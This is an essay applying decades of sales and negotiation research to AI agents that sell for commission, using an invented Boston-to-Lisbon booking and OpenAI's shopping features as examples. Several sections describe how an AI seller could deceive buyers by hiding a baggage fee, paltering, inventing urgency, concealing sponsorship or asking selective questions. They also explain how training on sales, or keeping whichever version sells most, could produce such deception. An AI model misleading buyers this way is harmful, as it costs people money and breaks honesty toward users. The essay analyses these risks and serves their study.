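# What sales and negotiation research predicts about AI agents that earn commission

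## How AI sellers are paid and how a seller can mislead

An AI seller is an AI agent that recommends or sells products for a company that gains from the sale. AI sellers answer questions on shop websites, suggest flights and hotels on travel sites, and talk to shoppers inside chatbots such as ChatGPT. The company that gains from the sale is the agent's operator, which deploys the agent, writes its instructions and receives the money. Commission is money that depends on a sale, whether it goes to a human seller or to an operator.

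Commission gives a seller a reason to mislead. Researchers in marketing, economics and negotiation have studied for decades when human sellers do so and what stops them. Different researchers emphasize pay, conscience, repeat business and reputation, or monitoring and liability. The implications of each view for AI sellers depend on how the operator earns its money and how that money comes to affect what the AI writes.

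### Where the operator's money comes from

In the simplest arrangement, a shop runs an agent on its own website and keeps the proceeds. Walmart does this with an agent called Sparky, which it is also taking beyond its own site, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). BigCommerce, which supplies software for online shops, is bringing similar agents to its merchants. Retailers use these agents to keep customers on their own sites and increase sales, according to PYMNTS's *BigCommerce and Firmly Hand Every Merchant a Walmart-Style AI Agent* (2026).

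Travel sites mostly sell other companies' products. An airline or hotel pays the site a share of each booking, and the share can vary by supplier. Affiliate fees work similarly. A website sends a buyer to a merchant, and the merchant pays the website if the buyer orders. Unequal rates reward steering, which means moving a buyer towards the option that pays the seller more. *TourMart* (2026) presents a tool for auditing steering in travel agents built on language models.

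OpenAI tried charging merchants a fee for sales in ChatGPT but has since moved away from it. In September 2025 it launched Instant Checkout, which let shoppers pay without leaving the chat. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) described "a small fee on completed purchases" for merchants and said the fee did not influence product results. But the same announcement listed Instant Checkout among the factors for ranking merchants that sold the same product. OpenAI gave the user's experience as the reason, but this meant that a feature that earned OpenAI money could move a merchant up the list. For Shopify merchants, the fee was 4% of each sale from late January 2026, as Lagonsin reported in *OpenAI to charge 4% fee on Shopify ChatGPT checkout* (2026).

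In March 2026, OpenAI conceded in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that Instant Checkout had been too inflexible, and it let merchants use their own checkouts. ChatGPT Wallet followed in November and lets OpenAI's "dots" agents pay for each purchase once the user has approved it. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) cites CNBC reporting that OpenAI takes no cut of these purchases for now. United Airlines said in November that it would block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its platform.

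OpenAI's ad business passed an annual rate of $1 billion in August 2026 and has 100,000 advertisers, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lets businesses claim ChatGPT profiles and launch their own agents* (2026). OpenAI states on its help pages that ads are labeled, run on separate systems and do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It chooses which ad to show by "expected relevance and outcomes". In September it began testing Sponsored Agents, which it introduced in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks an ad starts a conversation with an agent sponsored by a business. An advertising fee that is due whether or not anyone buys is not strictly commission, but an advertiser whose ads sell nothing will presumably stop paying.

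OpenAI states in the current version of its help page, *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, that ChatGPT's ordinary product results "are not ads". OpenAI ranks merchants by factors such as availability, price, quality and whether the merchant is the maker or primary seller, and no longer lists Instant Checkout among them. Another copy of the page, apparently an older one, also includes an assurance that OpenAI's partnerships do not influence the results, which the current version omits. Because outsiders cannot inspect the system, neither the assurances nor the change in wording proves anything about how the ranking works.

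### Advisers and representatives

People expect an independent financial adviser to serve the client, even when the best advice is to buy nothing. A car salesperson works for the dealer, and most customers discount the salesperson's praise accordingly. Tannenbaum (2026), in *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, makes the same distinction for AI. A general assistant should help buyers compare options and leave them free not to purchase, while a merchant's agent also guides suitable buyers towards a next step, such as an order or a demonstration. Tannenbaum works for Aiso, which monitors how brands appear in AI answers, and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

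Tannenbaum's counts suggest that general assistants mostly write like advisers. Of 279 first replies by older GPT models to requests for help with a choice, 63 contained a recommending phrase such as "best option", and none contained a phrase for closing a sale, such as "add to cart". In a 2026 sample, GPT-5.4 used closing phrases in none of its answers to prompts that asked for a recommendation and in about 9.5% of its answers to those that mentioned buying or booking. Phrase counts are a crude measure, because an answer can strongly promote a product without using any of the counted phrases.

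Both roles now exist within ChatGPT. Since November 2026, eligible US online shops and service firms have been able to run a Business Agent, which answers customers using the merchant's own product details. Constantin reports that OpenAI labels these chats and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers. OpenAI's rules require the agents to disclose that they are AI, keep prices accurate and avoid pressure tactics. The agents are free at launch, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Businesses In ChatGPT, Letting Companies Claim Profiles*. A merchant can pay to run an ad that leads to its agent.

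Labelling an AI agent as an adviser or a dealer helps only where the two roles are separate. A "trip assistant" on a travel site looks like an adviser, but its operator earns money like a dealer. Travellers who take it for an adviser have no reason to discount its praise, so a misleading sentence can do more harm there than in a chat under a merchant's name.

### How commission affects what an AI writes

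A human seller can spend commission and usually wants more of it, but when an AI model makes a sale, the whole commission goes to its operator. The commission can still change the model's behaviour if the operator writes instructions to sell more into the prompt, rewards sales in training, or regularly keeps whichever version sells most.

The prompt is the most direct of these. Before a conversation begins, the operator gives the model instructions, which can name preferred products, state commission rates or assign the role of salesperson. For example, a merchant's Business Agent follows "guidelines you control", according to OpenAI's *Businesses in ChatGPT*.

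Tannenbaum ran a small test of how a sales role alone affects a model's replies. In each of five scenarios, GPT-5-nano received the same invented product facts and buyer's message twice, once with instructions to act as a truthful general assistant and once as a responsible sales representative. It proposed a concrete next step in all five scenarios as a sales representative and in two as an assistant. It made a clear and correct product choice in three of the five in both roles. Some replies also contained offers that the facts did not support. Because the test had only one reply per scenario and role, it illustrates how a role could affect replies but doesn't measure the size of the effect. Other researchers have run larger experiments that include commission in the prompt.

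Training can make a model push for sales even if no one instructs it to. A developer has the model hold many sales conversations, scores each one by whether a purchase followed, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. A sale made by concealing a charge scores the same as one made by finding a good match, so training encourages both unless the developer penalises concealment. Companies already train models to sell, including Javo, which learned from commercial dialogues. Tannenbaum cites a company-affiliated field study in which Javo achieved higher conversion (the share of visitors or conversations that end in a purchase, booking or sign-up) than an agent built on a leading general model, though the study did not establish why.

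A company can end up with a misleading agent with even less intent if it selects the version that earns the most. Suppose a travel site tries two versions of its agent on 100,000 conversations each. One version mentions a baggage charge, and 3.0% of its conversations end in a booking. The other happens to leave the charge out, and 3.3% do. At $90 of commission per booking, the 300 extra bookings bring in $27,000, so the operator keeps the second version, though nobody at the company decided to hide anything. Firms already compare sales channels by conversion rate. Axios reports that Walmart's Daniel Danker said purchases inside ChatGPT converted at a third of the rate of those that sent the shopper to Walmart's website.

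These differences affect what evidence an investigator of an AI seller can find. If a prompt favours one airline, the investigator can read the instruction. Evidence of a training reward exists only in the developer's records and the model's behaviour, and selection may leave no evidence beyond a log of discarded versions.

### Ways to mislead

An invented booking illustrates the main forms. A traveller wants to fly from Boston to Lisbon with a suitcase and must arrive by noon on Saturday for a wedding. Fare A costs $900 plus $75 for the suitcase and has a tight connection in London. Fare B costs $940, includes the suitcase and flies nonstop. The operator earns $90 on Fare A and $30 on Fare B.

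| Form | What the seller does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | States something untrue | "Fare A includes your suitcase." |
| Omission | Leaves out a fact that matters to the choice | Gives Fare A's price and times but never mentions the $75 charge |
| Paltering | Misleads with statements that are each true | The traveller asks about bringing a suitcase, and the seller replies: "Yes, the airline takes suitcases up to 23 kilos." |
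| Exaggerated praise | Praises in terms too vague to check | "There is no better way to fly to Lisbon." |
| False urgency | Invents a shortage or a deadline | "Only two seats left at this price," when forty remain |
| Hidden sponsorship | Conceals a payment behind a recommendation or ranking | Puts Fare A first because its airline paid for the position, without a label |
| Unsuitable recommendation | Recommends something that does not fit the buyer's needs | Recommends the tight connection to someone who cannot risk arriving late |

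The forms overlap, and any of them can end in misselling, which means selling a buyer something unsuitable that they would have refused if given an honest account. Some forms are easier for an outsider to prove than others. An outsider can check the fare conditions to see whether a suitcase is included. But to prove paltering, they have to judge what the traveller understood from a true sentence, and to prove that a recommendation was unsuitable, they have to know what the traveller needed. OpenAI's *Commerce policies* forbid merchants to misrepresent prices, availability or key characteristics. They also forbid misleading activity in general, a ban that is much harder to enforce.

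An AI seller can also mislead through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines a shopping assistant that tends to ask about whichever attribute favours a sponsored product. The component that makes the final recommendation has no information about the sponsorship and faithfully follows the shopper's answers. In the Lisbon booking, an assistant could ask how much the traveller cares about a low fare but never ask about the arrival time, which would make Fare A look like the honest match. The paper tests synthetic shoppers, so it can help show whether such steering is possible, but not how often real buyers encounter it.

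### The seller's trade-off

The seller's trade-off is the comparison between what misleading a buyer brings in and what it costs. A seller gains from misleading when

b × d > p × F + R + c

On the left, b is the commission and d is the added chance of a sale. On the right, p is the chance of being caught, F is the penalty, and R is the future business lost. The last term, c, is the moral cost, which is the gain a person gives up to avoid lying even when no one would find out. R is separate from p × F because a disappointed customer can go elsewhere without reporting anyone.

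Suppose a seller hides the suitcase charge to sell Fare A. The commission is $90 and hiding the charge raises the chance of a sale by 0.3, so the expected gain is $27. If p is 0.02, F is $500, and R and c are $5 each, the expected penalty is $10 and the total cost is $20, so misleading is profitable. If p doubles to 0.04, the cost rises to $30 and misleading loses money. The seller breaks even when p is 0.034.

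Small changes to other terms can also reverse the result. With p at 0.04, a seller with no moral cost faces a cost of only $25, so misleading becomes profitable. Steering changes the left side, because if the traveller would otherwise have bought Fare B, the seller gains only the $60 difference between the two commissions. At the same d of 0.3, that is worth $18, which is less than even the original $20.

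Few sellers do this calculation, and the terms are rarely known or independent of one another. The formula also leaves out the buyer's loss, so a missed wedding counts only if it makes a penalty more likely or larger, drives away customers or troubles the seller. The formula is still useful for organising the evidence, because people who disagree about what keeps sellers honest emphasise different terms, whether pay (b), conscience (c), repeat business and reputation (R), or monitoring and liability (p and F). The terms also depend on the product. The Lisbon traveller will discover the suitcase charge at the airport. With a credence good, the buyer cannot tell even afterwards whether the product or service was the right one, and so may never discover that they were misled. In that case p and R are both small.

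Several terms in the formula change their meaning when the seller is an AI. The operator bears the penalty and the lost business, so a fine that might frighten a salesperson can affect the AI only if the operator responds by changing the prompt, the training or the version it uses. In c, training takes the place of conscience, since a model trained not to deceive may forgo a sale that a lie would have won. But the developer can change c with further training, and c is the same for every copy of the model.

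Selecting versions by conversion can also favor one that hides the charge even when doing so loses the operator money, which no careful seller would choose. Suppose p is 0.05 and c is zero. Hiding the charge then gains the operator $27 per conversation but costs it $30 in expected penalties and lost business. The extra bookings appear in the sales figures within days, while the complaints, fines and customer departures may take months. By then the operator has already kept the version that hides the charge.

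## The view that pay decides whether sellers mislead

Economists usually explain misselling by how sellers are paid. They assume only that sellers' behaviour changes with their pay, which can be true even of sellers with a conscience. A firm that pays for sales will get more of them, including some that an honest adviser would have talked the customer out of. This view treats b, the commission, as the most important term in the seller's trade-off.

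### Paying for one task among several

Many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure output and reward it. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explained that most jobs have several parts and employers can measure only some of them. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers have reason to spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity or creative thinking. A factory that pays per item may get more items, but they may be of worse quality or the machines may wear out.

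In the simplest version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, workers care only about their total effort, not how they divide it between tasks. If one task pays a bonus and the other pays nothing, they put all their effort into the first. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a builder who renovates a house. The homeowner can check whether the builder finishes on time but cannot measure attention to detail, and the job is worthless without it. The best contract then has a fixed price and no bonus for finishing on time. This result depends on the assumption that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

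Often a bonus draws away only part of the effort. If the worker does not mind risk, the best commission is

value of selling − (advice lost per hour of selling × value of advice)

Suppose an extra hour of selling is worth $60 to a firm, an extra hour of careful advice is worth $100, and each extra hour of selling takes half an hour away from advice. The best commission is then $60 − 0.5 × $100, or $10 per hour of selling. If advice were worth $120 an hour, the firm should pay no commission.

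Holmstrom and Milgrom found some support for the model in earlier research on electronics companies. These companies tended to employ their own salespeople rather than use independent representatives when each person's sales were hard to measure. Under the model, one remedy is to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, and to offer strong incentives only in the first.

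This theory explains neglect better than deception. It can explain why a salesperson on commission never asks when the Lisbon traveller has to arrive, but not why the salesperson would say that the fare includes a suitcase when it doesn't.

### How a firm comes to tolerate misselling

*Misselling through Agents* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2009) presents a model in which bad advice is profitable. A firm sells one product through an agent, who has to find customers and then advise them. The product benefits some customers and harms others. The agent can tell, at least roughly, which kind each customer is, but the firm sees only whether the agent made a sale and, sometimes, a later complaint.

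The firm can't tell an agent who found an unsuitable customer and advised against buying from one who never looked for customers, because neither brings in a sale. The firm therefore has to pay for sales to get the agent to search, and the agent can earn the same commission by selling to someone the product will harm.

The firm can counter this by adding a salary and withholding both salary and commission if a complaint shows that a sale was unsuitable. The salary gives the agent something to lose. In the simple version of the model, where the agent knows for certain whether the product suits the customer, the cheapest pay that produces only suitable sales is

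commission = search cost ÷ (chance of finding a customer × share of customers who are suitable)

salary = commission × (1 − chance of detection) ÷ chance of detection

Suppose a round of searching takes the agent $40 worth of effort and finds a customer half the time, and the product suits 80% of customers. A search then leads to a suitable sale 40% of the time, so the commission has to be $100 to cover the effort. If the firm detects half of all unsuitable sales, it also has to pay a $100 salary to remove the gain from bad advice. An agent who meets an unsuitable customer can then keep the $100 salary by advising against the purchase, or sell and have an even chance of $200 or nothing, which is also worth $100 on average. Without the salary, the agent would earn nothing by advising against the purchase and an average of $50 by selling.

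But honest advice costs the firm money. Its wage bill under this scheme averages $140 per round. If it didn't care about suitability, it could pay $80 for every sale and nothing otherwise, for an average of $40. The extra $100 per round prevents one unsuitable sale every ten rounds, so at an unchanged price the firm does better by tolerating misselling unless each unsuitable sale costs it more than $1,000 in fines, compensation and lost business, after subtracting the profit on the sale. An owner who sells in person has already done the searching when the customer appears, and would turn down any sale likely to lose money.

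The table uses the same invented figures and changes one at a time.

| Situation | Commission | Salary | Net loss per unsuitable sale above which honest advice pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm detects 50% of unsuitable sales | $100 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Firm detects 80% | $100 | $25 | $250 |
| Firm detects 20% | $100 | $400 | $4,000 |
| Firm detects 50%, but agent finds a customer only a quarter of the time | $200 | $200 | $4,000 |

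In the full model, the agent has only a noisy indication of whether the product suits the customer, and the firm chooses how sure the agent must be before recommending it. This model supports the same conclusion. Firms tolerate more misselling when detection is poor, penalties are low or customers are hard to find. Competition can reduce misselling or increase it. It lowers prices, which makes each sale less worth pushing, but it also leaves each firm with fewer potential customers, so the firm has to give its agents stronger incentives to look for them. Advice improves if one person finds the customers and another advises them, because the adviser no longer needs a reward for the search.

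Customers in this model know roughly how much misselling to expect and pay less because of it, so a firm that could prove its advice was honest would gain. Real customers may be less wary. Inderst and Ottaviani cite reports that British financial institutions paid £12 billion in compensation after a review of private pension sales in 1994.

*Misselling (financial) products* analyses a firm that can pay its agents, such as mortgage brokers, only commission, and concludes that such a firm can enforce good advice only up to a limit. An airline that pays a travel site for each booking is in a similar position. Even if the airline wanted the site to turn away unsuitable passengers, it would have no salary to withhold.

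### What commissioned sellers do

India's life insurance market is a good place to test these ideas because whole life insurance, one of its main products, is a much worse deal for most buyers than term insurance, the other. Term insurance pays out only if the buyer dies within a set period, while whole life insurance combines cover with savings. For *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) sent trained people posing as customers to insurance agents who earned commission. The paper's 2013 working version compares a ten-year savings policy from one large insurer with the same insurer's term policy plus a government savings certificate. For the same money, the term policy and certificate together gave about ten times as much cover and 23% more cash at the end.

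The agents earned far more from whole life insurance, the worse product, than from term insurance. Under one arrangement between an insurer and a bank, first-year commission could reach 35% of the premium on whole life policies and 25% on term policies. The premiums differed even more. At the state-owned Life Insurance Corporation, 500,000 rupees of cover cost 25,186 rupees a year as whole life insurance, which includes savings, and 2,767 rupees as term insurance. If the same commission ceilings applied there, an agent could make about 8,800 rupees in the first year from the whole life policy and 690 from the term policy.

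Anagol and colleagues randomly varied what the customers said. Some said they wanted to protect their families affordably, which called for term insurance. Others said they lacked the discipline to save on their own, which might justify whole life. Each customer also mentioned hearing that one of the two was a good product. When the customer needed term insurance, 5% of agents recommended only term, and 74% recommended only whole life.

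Agents gave about as much weight to what customers had heard as to what they needed. They were 12 percentage points more likely to recommend term insurance to customers who needed it, and 10 points more likely to recommend it to customers who had heard it was good. Agents went along with customers' mistaken beliefs even when correcting them would have led to a higher commission. This makes more sense if sellers multiply the commission by the chance of a sale than if they simply push whatever pays most, since a customer who is told "you're wrong" may leave.

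A rule change during the study gave further evidence. From July 2010, agents had to disclose their commission on savings policies linked to the stock market. When customers asked about these policies, agents recommended one in 80% to 90% of visits before the rule and in 40% to 65% afterwards. Agents mostly switched to recommending whole life policies, which also paid high commissions but did not require disclosure. They recommended term insurance no more often than before. The agents visited before the rule differed in some ways from those visited after it, and adjusting for some of these differences reduces the estimated fall from 25 percentage points to 19.

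The study leaves little doubt that these commissioned agents gave terrible advice. It is less clear how much a lower commission would have improved their advice, because Anagol and colleagues did not vary the commission or compare these agents with agents on fixed salaries.

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) also sent people posing as clients to financial advisers, this time in the United States (*The Market for Financial Advice*). Some clients had portfolios reflecting a mistake that was profitable for advisers, such as chasing funds with high recent returns. Others held company stock or low-fee index funds, which were less profitable for advisers. The advisers encouraged clients to chase returns and recommended actively managed funds with higher fees, even to clients who already had a diversified, low-fee portfolio. The Indian agents might have been trying to please their customers,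 but that doesn't explain well why an adviser would encourage a client to leave a good portfolio for a more expensive one.

Pay can also affect which sellers stay in business. Schoar warned in a statement to the US Congress that honest advisers may struggle to compete for poorly informed clients, because less scrupulous advisers can attract those clients with exaggerated claims. Advice could then get worse even if no individual adviser became less honest.

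Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, measured how closely salespeople follow a pay formula. The company sold business software and paid a commission rate that rose with a salesperson's sales in the quarter. The Baseline Scenario's *The Cost of Comp Plans* (2014) reports a sample of 412 salespeople over seven years, with an average deal of about $350,000. Larkin calculated what each salesperson would have earned if a deal had closed a quarter earlier or later.

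Suppose a salesperson would earn a 10% commission on a $350,000 deal this quarter but only 2% next quarter. Waiting until next quarter to sell at full price would earn the salesperson $7,000, while closing now at a 10% discount would earn $31,500 and cost the company $35,000 in revenue. The salespeople in Larkin's study gave larger discounts in quarters when closing earned them more, which cost the company between 6% and 8% of its revenue. Buyers benefited from these discounts, so the study is not evidence of misselling, but it shows that experienced salespeople notice the details of their pay scheme and act on them at the expense of anyone the scheme doesn't protect.

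### Sales targets

People may cheat to reach a target even when reaching it earns them nothing. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) asked participants to make words out of sets of letters and then check their own work. Participants given a specific goal were more likely to overstate their results than those told to do their best, whether or not there was a cash reward for reaching the goal. The effect was strongest among people who had just missed it. This counts against the view that pay alone decides whether sellers mislead. A manager who replaced commission with an unpaid sales target might still see some of the same behaviour.

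The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found in September 2016 that thousands of employees at the American bank Wells Fargo had tried to meet sales targets and earn bonuses by opening accounts and ordering cards without customers' permission. The bank's own analysis identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card accounts that customers might not have authorised. The bureau fined the bank $100 million, and penalties from two other authorities brought the total to $185 million.

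In a $3 billion settlement with US authorities in February 2020, Wells Fargo admitted that it had pressured employees to meet unrealistic sales goals between 2002 and 2016. It also accepted that leaders of its retail bank had known of misconduct as early as 2002 but kept the sales model. This fits Inderst and Ottaviani's account of a firm that tolerates bad sales because preventing them would be expensive. But the employees also feared for their jobs, so the effect of bonuses cannot be separated from the effect of that pressure.

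### What commission bans changed

If commission causes bad advice, banning it should help. Britain stopped investment companies from paying commission to financial advisers at the start of 2013, so advisers had to agree a fee with each client. In a 2014 review for the British regulator, the consultancy Europe Economics found that sales had moved from products that used to pay high commissions to those that had paid little or none, as the economists would expect. But Britain raised the qualifications that advisers needed at the same time, so the ban may not be the only cause of any improvement in advice.

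Advice became harder to get for people with modest savings. The *Financial Advice Market Review* (2016), by the British Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority, reported that the share of advice firms requiring a portfolio of more than £100,000 rose from about 13% in 2013 to 32% in 2015. Clients had always paid for advice through the price of the products, but many were unwilling to pay a visible fee. Whether people were worse off without advice depends on how good it would have been, and someone whose adviser would have behaved like the Indian agents might have benefited from losing access.

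The Netherlands also banned commission in 2013, on mortgages and complex products such as life insurance, and extended the ban to investment services a year later. Britain's ban excluded mortgages, so British mortgage brokers can still earn commission from lenders. A Dutch government evaluation in 2018 was broadly favourable and found no general loss of access to advice, although the fee discouraged some consumers from seeking it. The Dutch experience suggests that a ban does not inevitably create a large advice gap, but the two countries differ in too many ways for a simple comparison.

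Some economists who believe commission can cause bad advice are still wary of restricting it. Inderst and Ottaviani (2012), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, argue that caps on commission and compulsory disclosure can have unintended effects on welfare. A supplier with low costs can afford to pay a higher commission, so advisers who favor products with higher commissions will sometimes direct customers to the more efficient supplier. Removing the difference in commissions removes this benefit along with the bias. Advisers may still recommend unsuitable products, but a high commission does not prove that a product is bad.

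### Advisers who follow their own advice

Advisers who recommend expensive funds only for the money would be expected to buy cheap ones for themselves. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, examined the personal accounts of Canadian advisers and found that most invested their own money much as they advised their clients to. The advisers traded frequently, chased returns and preferred expensive actively managed funds to cheap index funds. They kept investing this way after leaving the industry, when they no longer had clients to impress.

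The most serious objection to the view that pay decides is that many advisers seem to give poor advice because they believe it is good. Neither a commission ban nor a heavier fine would correct a sincere mistake. The Indian agents may have been mistaken too. Anagol and colleagues note that the official study guide for new agents described whole life insurance as a unique product that no combination of other products could replicate.

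Defenders of the pay view reply that commission can shape what advisers believe. An article in Firstlinks, an Australian investment newsletter, describes how easily advisers persuade themselves that the products they earn commission on are the best, and how they deny any bias even after it has been demonstrated. Firms that depend on commission may also prefer to hire people who already believe in the products. Such beliefs could easily outlast the job. But this reply makes the theory hard to refute, because both a cynical adviser and a sincere one would count as evidence for it.

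Sudden changes in behaviour are better evidence for the pay view. The Indian agents stopped recommending many of the stock market policies almost as soon as they had to disclose the commission, though they had learned nothing new about the policies. Larkin's salespeople changed their discounts from one quarter to the next. Mistaken beliefs cannot easily explain either change, but they do explain the Canadian advisers' own portfolios. The pay view can explain those portfolios only if commission shaped the advisers' beliefs. For human sellers, the evidence supports a role for both pay and mistaken beliefs, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

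### Predictions for an AI seller

The effects of pay and mistaken belief should be easier to separate with an AI seller than with a human one, because a researcher can give the same model the same product facts and change only the commission. If pay matters, the model should steer buyers more as the commission rate rises, but if it is only repeating mistaken beliefs about the products, its recommendation should stay the same.

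Steering should depend on the difference between the commissions. If both Lisbon fares paid $90, the operator would earn more overall but would have no reason to prefer one to the other. The Indian results also suggest that an AI seller under pressure to close sales will steer undecided buyers more than buyers with a firm preference, because contradicting a firm preference risks losing the sale. A test that changes only the prompt could miss some steering, because a model that ignores a commission rate stated there could still have learned to steer in training.

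The multitask model predicts that optimising an AI seller for conversion alone will make it less accurate, though for a somewhat different reason than in people. A salesperson has limited hours, so time spent persuading customers leaves less for checking facts. An AI seller can check the fare conditions and still write a persuasive reply, so its accuracy should suffer mainly where the truth would lose sales. It would stop mentioning the $75 suitcase charge but still mention the free meal, and its score on a test that averaged accuracy over all product facts might barely fall.

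Inderst and Ottaviani's model also gives a reason for optimism about AI sellers. A human agent needs a commission to look for customers, and the firm tolerates misselling because it would have to pay more to keep that agent honest. An AI seller needs no such reward. In the numerical case above, the $1,000 threshold would fall to zero, and the operator could insist on suitable recommendations without paying extra wages. It would still have to find out which recommendations were suitable, which is much harder than counting bookings. An operator that does this should be able to missell less than a firm with a commissioned sales force. An operator that measures only conversion would recreate the misselling problem even though it pays no commission.

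## The view that conscience restrains sellers

Many people turn down money they could get by lying, even when nobody could catch them. Behavioural economists and psychologists have measured this reluctance in hundreds of experiments, and some think it keeps sellers more honest than their pay would predict. These researchers treat c, the moral cost, as the most important term in the seller's trade-off. They also study the excuses that let people with a conscience mislead others.

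### How much people lie when they could get away with it

In *Deception: The Role of Consequences* (2005), Gneezy put pairs of strangers in roughly the position of a seller and a buyer. The sender knew how much each of two options would pay both players. The receiver knew none of the amounts and chose an option after reading one message from the sender. The sender could write either that Option A would earn the receiver more or that Option B would. Option A was always better for the receiver, so recommending Option B was a lie.

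| Option A pays sender / receiver | Option B pays sender / receiver | Senders who lied | Players who chose Option B when they could do so directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 / $6 | $6 / $5 | 36% | 66% |
| $5 / $15 | $6 / $5 | 17% | 42% |
| $5 / $15 | $15 / $5 | 52% | 91% |

The last column comes from a version without messages, in which the first player chose an option and the second had no say. Receivers had followed about 80% of the messages, so Gneezy carried out each direct choice with a probability of 80% to keep the expected payoffs the same. People who cared only about their own and the other player's money, and not about lying, would have chosen Option B equally often in both versions. The share of people who lied to get Option B was 25 to 39 percentage points lower than the share who chose it directly.

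The size of the other player's loss mattered too. In the first two rows, a lie earned the sender an extra $1, but senders lied half as often when it cost the receiver $10 instead of $1. Conscience therefore seems to restrain sellers more when a lie would do the buyer more harm. When the harm stayed at $10 and the sender's gain rose from $1 to $10, the share who lied tripled, as the pay view predicts.

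Much more evidence comes from a simpler task, in which a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and receives more money for a higher one. Researchers can't tell whether any one person lied, but they can compare a group's reports with what chance would produce. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, covering more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If each point on the die pays a dollar, people who report honestly average $3.50 and people who always report a six get $6. A group that lied as much as the average in these studies would get about $4.09 per person.

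Larger stakes had almost no effect on how much people misreported, even though the most they could gain by it ranged from a few cents to $50. This is hard to reconcile with Gneezy's results, and with the seller's trade-off if the seller's reluctance to lie is fixed and a large enough commission can outweigh it. One difference is that Gneezy's senders misled a particular person, while most die-rollers took money from the experimenter. But Abeler and colleagues found almost a dozen studies in which the money came from another participant, and people behaved much the same in those.

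Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why people hold back from lying. Participants lied less when a computer recorded the true outcome, even though the procedure protected them from any consequences. Raising the chance of the high-paying outcome from 10% to 60%, which made claiming it look less suspicious, increased the share who lied by almost 30 percentage points. Of the many explanations that Abeler and colleagues tested, only those that combined a wish to be honest with a wish to be seen as honest fit the findings. The second motive could also explain why so many people in the older studies told partial lies, such as reporting a five when a six would have paid more.

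None of these participants sold anything for a living, and people who dislike misleading customers may avoid sales jobs. Research cited in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) does show that the die-roll task predicts some conduct outside the laboratory, including fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices. The used-car market offers indirect evidence, because private sellers manage to sell good cars without a warranty. If every seller lied whenever it was profitable, buyers would trust only dealers who offered one. *Deception and price in a market with asymmetric information* discusses the suggestion that buyers trust private sellers because many of them prefer to be honest.

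### Guilt depends on what the buyer expects

Some people who would not normally lie do so freely in certain settings. The poker player Phil Hellmuth once lied to an opponent about a hand that was already over, and wrote that he never lied outside poker. Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013), in *Deception: The Role of Guilt*, use the example to argue that guilt comes from letting someone down. In their model, a person's satisfaction is

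own money − guilt sensitivity × (what the other person expected − what the other person got)

with the bracket counted as zero if the other person got at least as much as they expected. The model reproduces the order of Gneezy's three results. Senders lie least when the lie disappoints the receiver badly and earns them little.

Suppose the Lisbon traveller will buy Fare A only if the seller hides the $75 suitcase charge, and the sale would earn the seller $90. The seller's guilt sensitivity is 1.5. If the traveller expects no extra charges, hiding this one causes $75 of disappointment and guilt equivalent to losing $112.50, which is more than the sale would earn, so the seller mentions the charge. But if the traveller already suspects about $50 in hidden fees, the disappointment is only $25 and the guilt $37.50, so the seller hides it.

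Battigalli and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning partly explains routine lying in car sales, because buyers there don't fully trust what sellers say. If the researchers are right, this distrust weakens one of the things that keep sellers honest. Their theory can't explain all reluctance to lie, since other experiments found that many people dislike telling a lie even when it would leave everyone better off.

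### Lies and omissions in negotiation

Negotiators have more ways to mislead than people reporting die rolls, and they can excuse it as normal hard bargaining. O'Connor and Carnevale (1997), in *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, studied a tactic that works when both sides secretly want the same thing. Suppose an employer and a job candidate both prefer a June start. The candidate pretends to want August, then agrees to June and asks for a higher salary in return. Participants in a laboratory study misrepresented a shared interest in 28% of negotiations, and doing so brought them favourable outcomes. Some stated a false preference, while others kept quiet when the other side offered what they wanted.

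Participants misled the other side more often when they were self-interested, and less often when both sides realised that they wanted the same thing. A buyer who understands the seller's interests is therefore harder to fool. Tenbrunsel (1998) found that higher stakes increased misrepresentation and also made negotiators expect more of it from the other side. Negotiators may use that expectation as an excuse, because misleading someone is easier to justify if you think they are about to mislead you.

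A buyer's obvious defence against deception is to ask direct questions. *Curtailing Deception* (Schweitzer and Croson, 1999) tested this in two studies, one with 80 participants and one with 74 negotiating pairs. The first found that direct questions reduced deception, as did a sense of solidarity between the two sides. One of the negotiations concerned a computer with a faulty hard drive. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) reports that no seller disclosed the fault when buyers did not ask about it directly. Sellers were far more likely to admit it when buyers asked.

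But some sellers who would otherwise have kept quiet may lie when asked. In their second study, Schweitzer and Croson found that direct questions were particularly effective at reducing omissions but might increase outright lies. A question removes the option of silence, so the seller must either lose the sale or lie. Most buyers are still better off asking, since they can at least quote a false answer in a complaint.

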